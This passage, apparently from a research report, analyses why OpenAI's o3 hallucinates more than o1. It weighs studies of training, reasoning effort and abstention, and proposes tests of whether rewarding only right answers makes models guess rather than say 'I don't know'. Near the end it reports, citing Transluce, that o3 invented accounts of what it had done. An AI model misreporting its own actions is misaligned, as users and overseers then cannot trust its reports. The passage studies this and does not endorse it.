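All four models with both kinds of training improved on both tests. Yao and colleagues conclude that the full sequence generally reduces hallucination, but they measured only accuracy. On PersonQA, o3 was also more accurate than o1, yet it hallucinated twice as often. DeepSeek-R1 could likewise have given both more right answers and more wrong ones than its predecessor. The study therefore does not contradict the experiments on abstention.

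Another result in Yao and colleagues' paper looks like a mistake. They tried to predict from a model's internal state whether its answer would be right, and report that this became much harder after reinforcement learning alone. But nine of the ten figures in their results table are identical to the models' accuracy on TriviaQA. One of the nine is 15.5%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no prediction. Someone probably copied the wrong numbers, so the table is not evidence that training destroys a model's internal signal of uncertainty.

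Longer reasoning when answering does not seem to be the main cause either. *HalluWorld* (2026) reports the same hallucination rate, 4.8%, for GPT-5.5 with reasoning off and at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at maximum effort, with most of the rise in questions about causes. In *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about terms and entities that do not exist, reasoning models hallucinated more than other models, but OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at medium effort than at low.

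Kirichenko and colleagues found that extra reasoning made two open models worse at abstaining on some questions, but their results for o1 were mixed. Together, these tests suggest that guessing depends more on how developers train reasoning models than on how long the models reason. Changing the effort setting does not undo the effects of training, so finding no difference between settings does not rule out training as a cause.

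Researchers still disagree about whether reasoning models generally hallucinate more. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds growing evidence that they do, but describes the question as still open for models that have gone through the full sequence of training.

### How far this explains o3

All the training experiments used open models, mostly with 8 billion parameters or fewer. OpenAI has not published the rewards, the training questions or intermediate versions from o3's reinforcement learning. Outsiders can query the finished model through the API, but they cannot retrain it with a reward for answering "I don't know" to see whether its hallucination rate falls.

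They could still narrow the possibilities. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that a fair comparison of abstention requires models to answer the same share of questions. On PersonQA, OpenAI could drop o3's least confident answers until it attempted 63% of the questions, as o1 did. If about 75% of the remaining answers were right, the only difference would be that o3 answers more questions. If fewer were right, o3 would also be worse than o1 at recalling facts or at judging its own confidence. An outsider could do the same on SimpleQA, estimating confidence by asking each question several times.

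The experiments are good evidence that rewarding only right answers can make a model abstain less and guess more. This is the most plausible explanation for o3's PersonQA result, but the evidence is only consistent with it and doesn't establish it. The same limit applies to explanations based on the larger amount of reinforcement learning, a change in rewards or the training with tools. Transluce's point about discarded chains of thought could plausibly explain why o3 invented accounts of what it had done, but not why it gave wrong answers about people. Abstaining less also can't explain why o3 added more unsupported claims than o1 in Vectara's summarising test, because neither model was declining to answer there.

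OpenAI does not appear to have published an explanation specific to o3, although the o3 system card called for more research. In a September 2025 post, OpenAI said that the statistical mechanisms behind hallucinations are understood, but the post discusses o4-mini and never mentions o3. The GPT-5 system card mentions o3 but gives only a general account of what reinforcement learning may teach a model.
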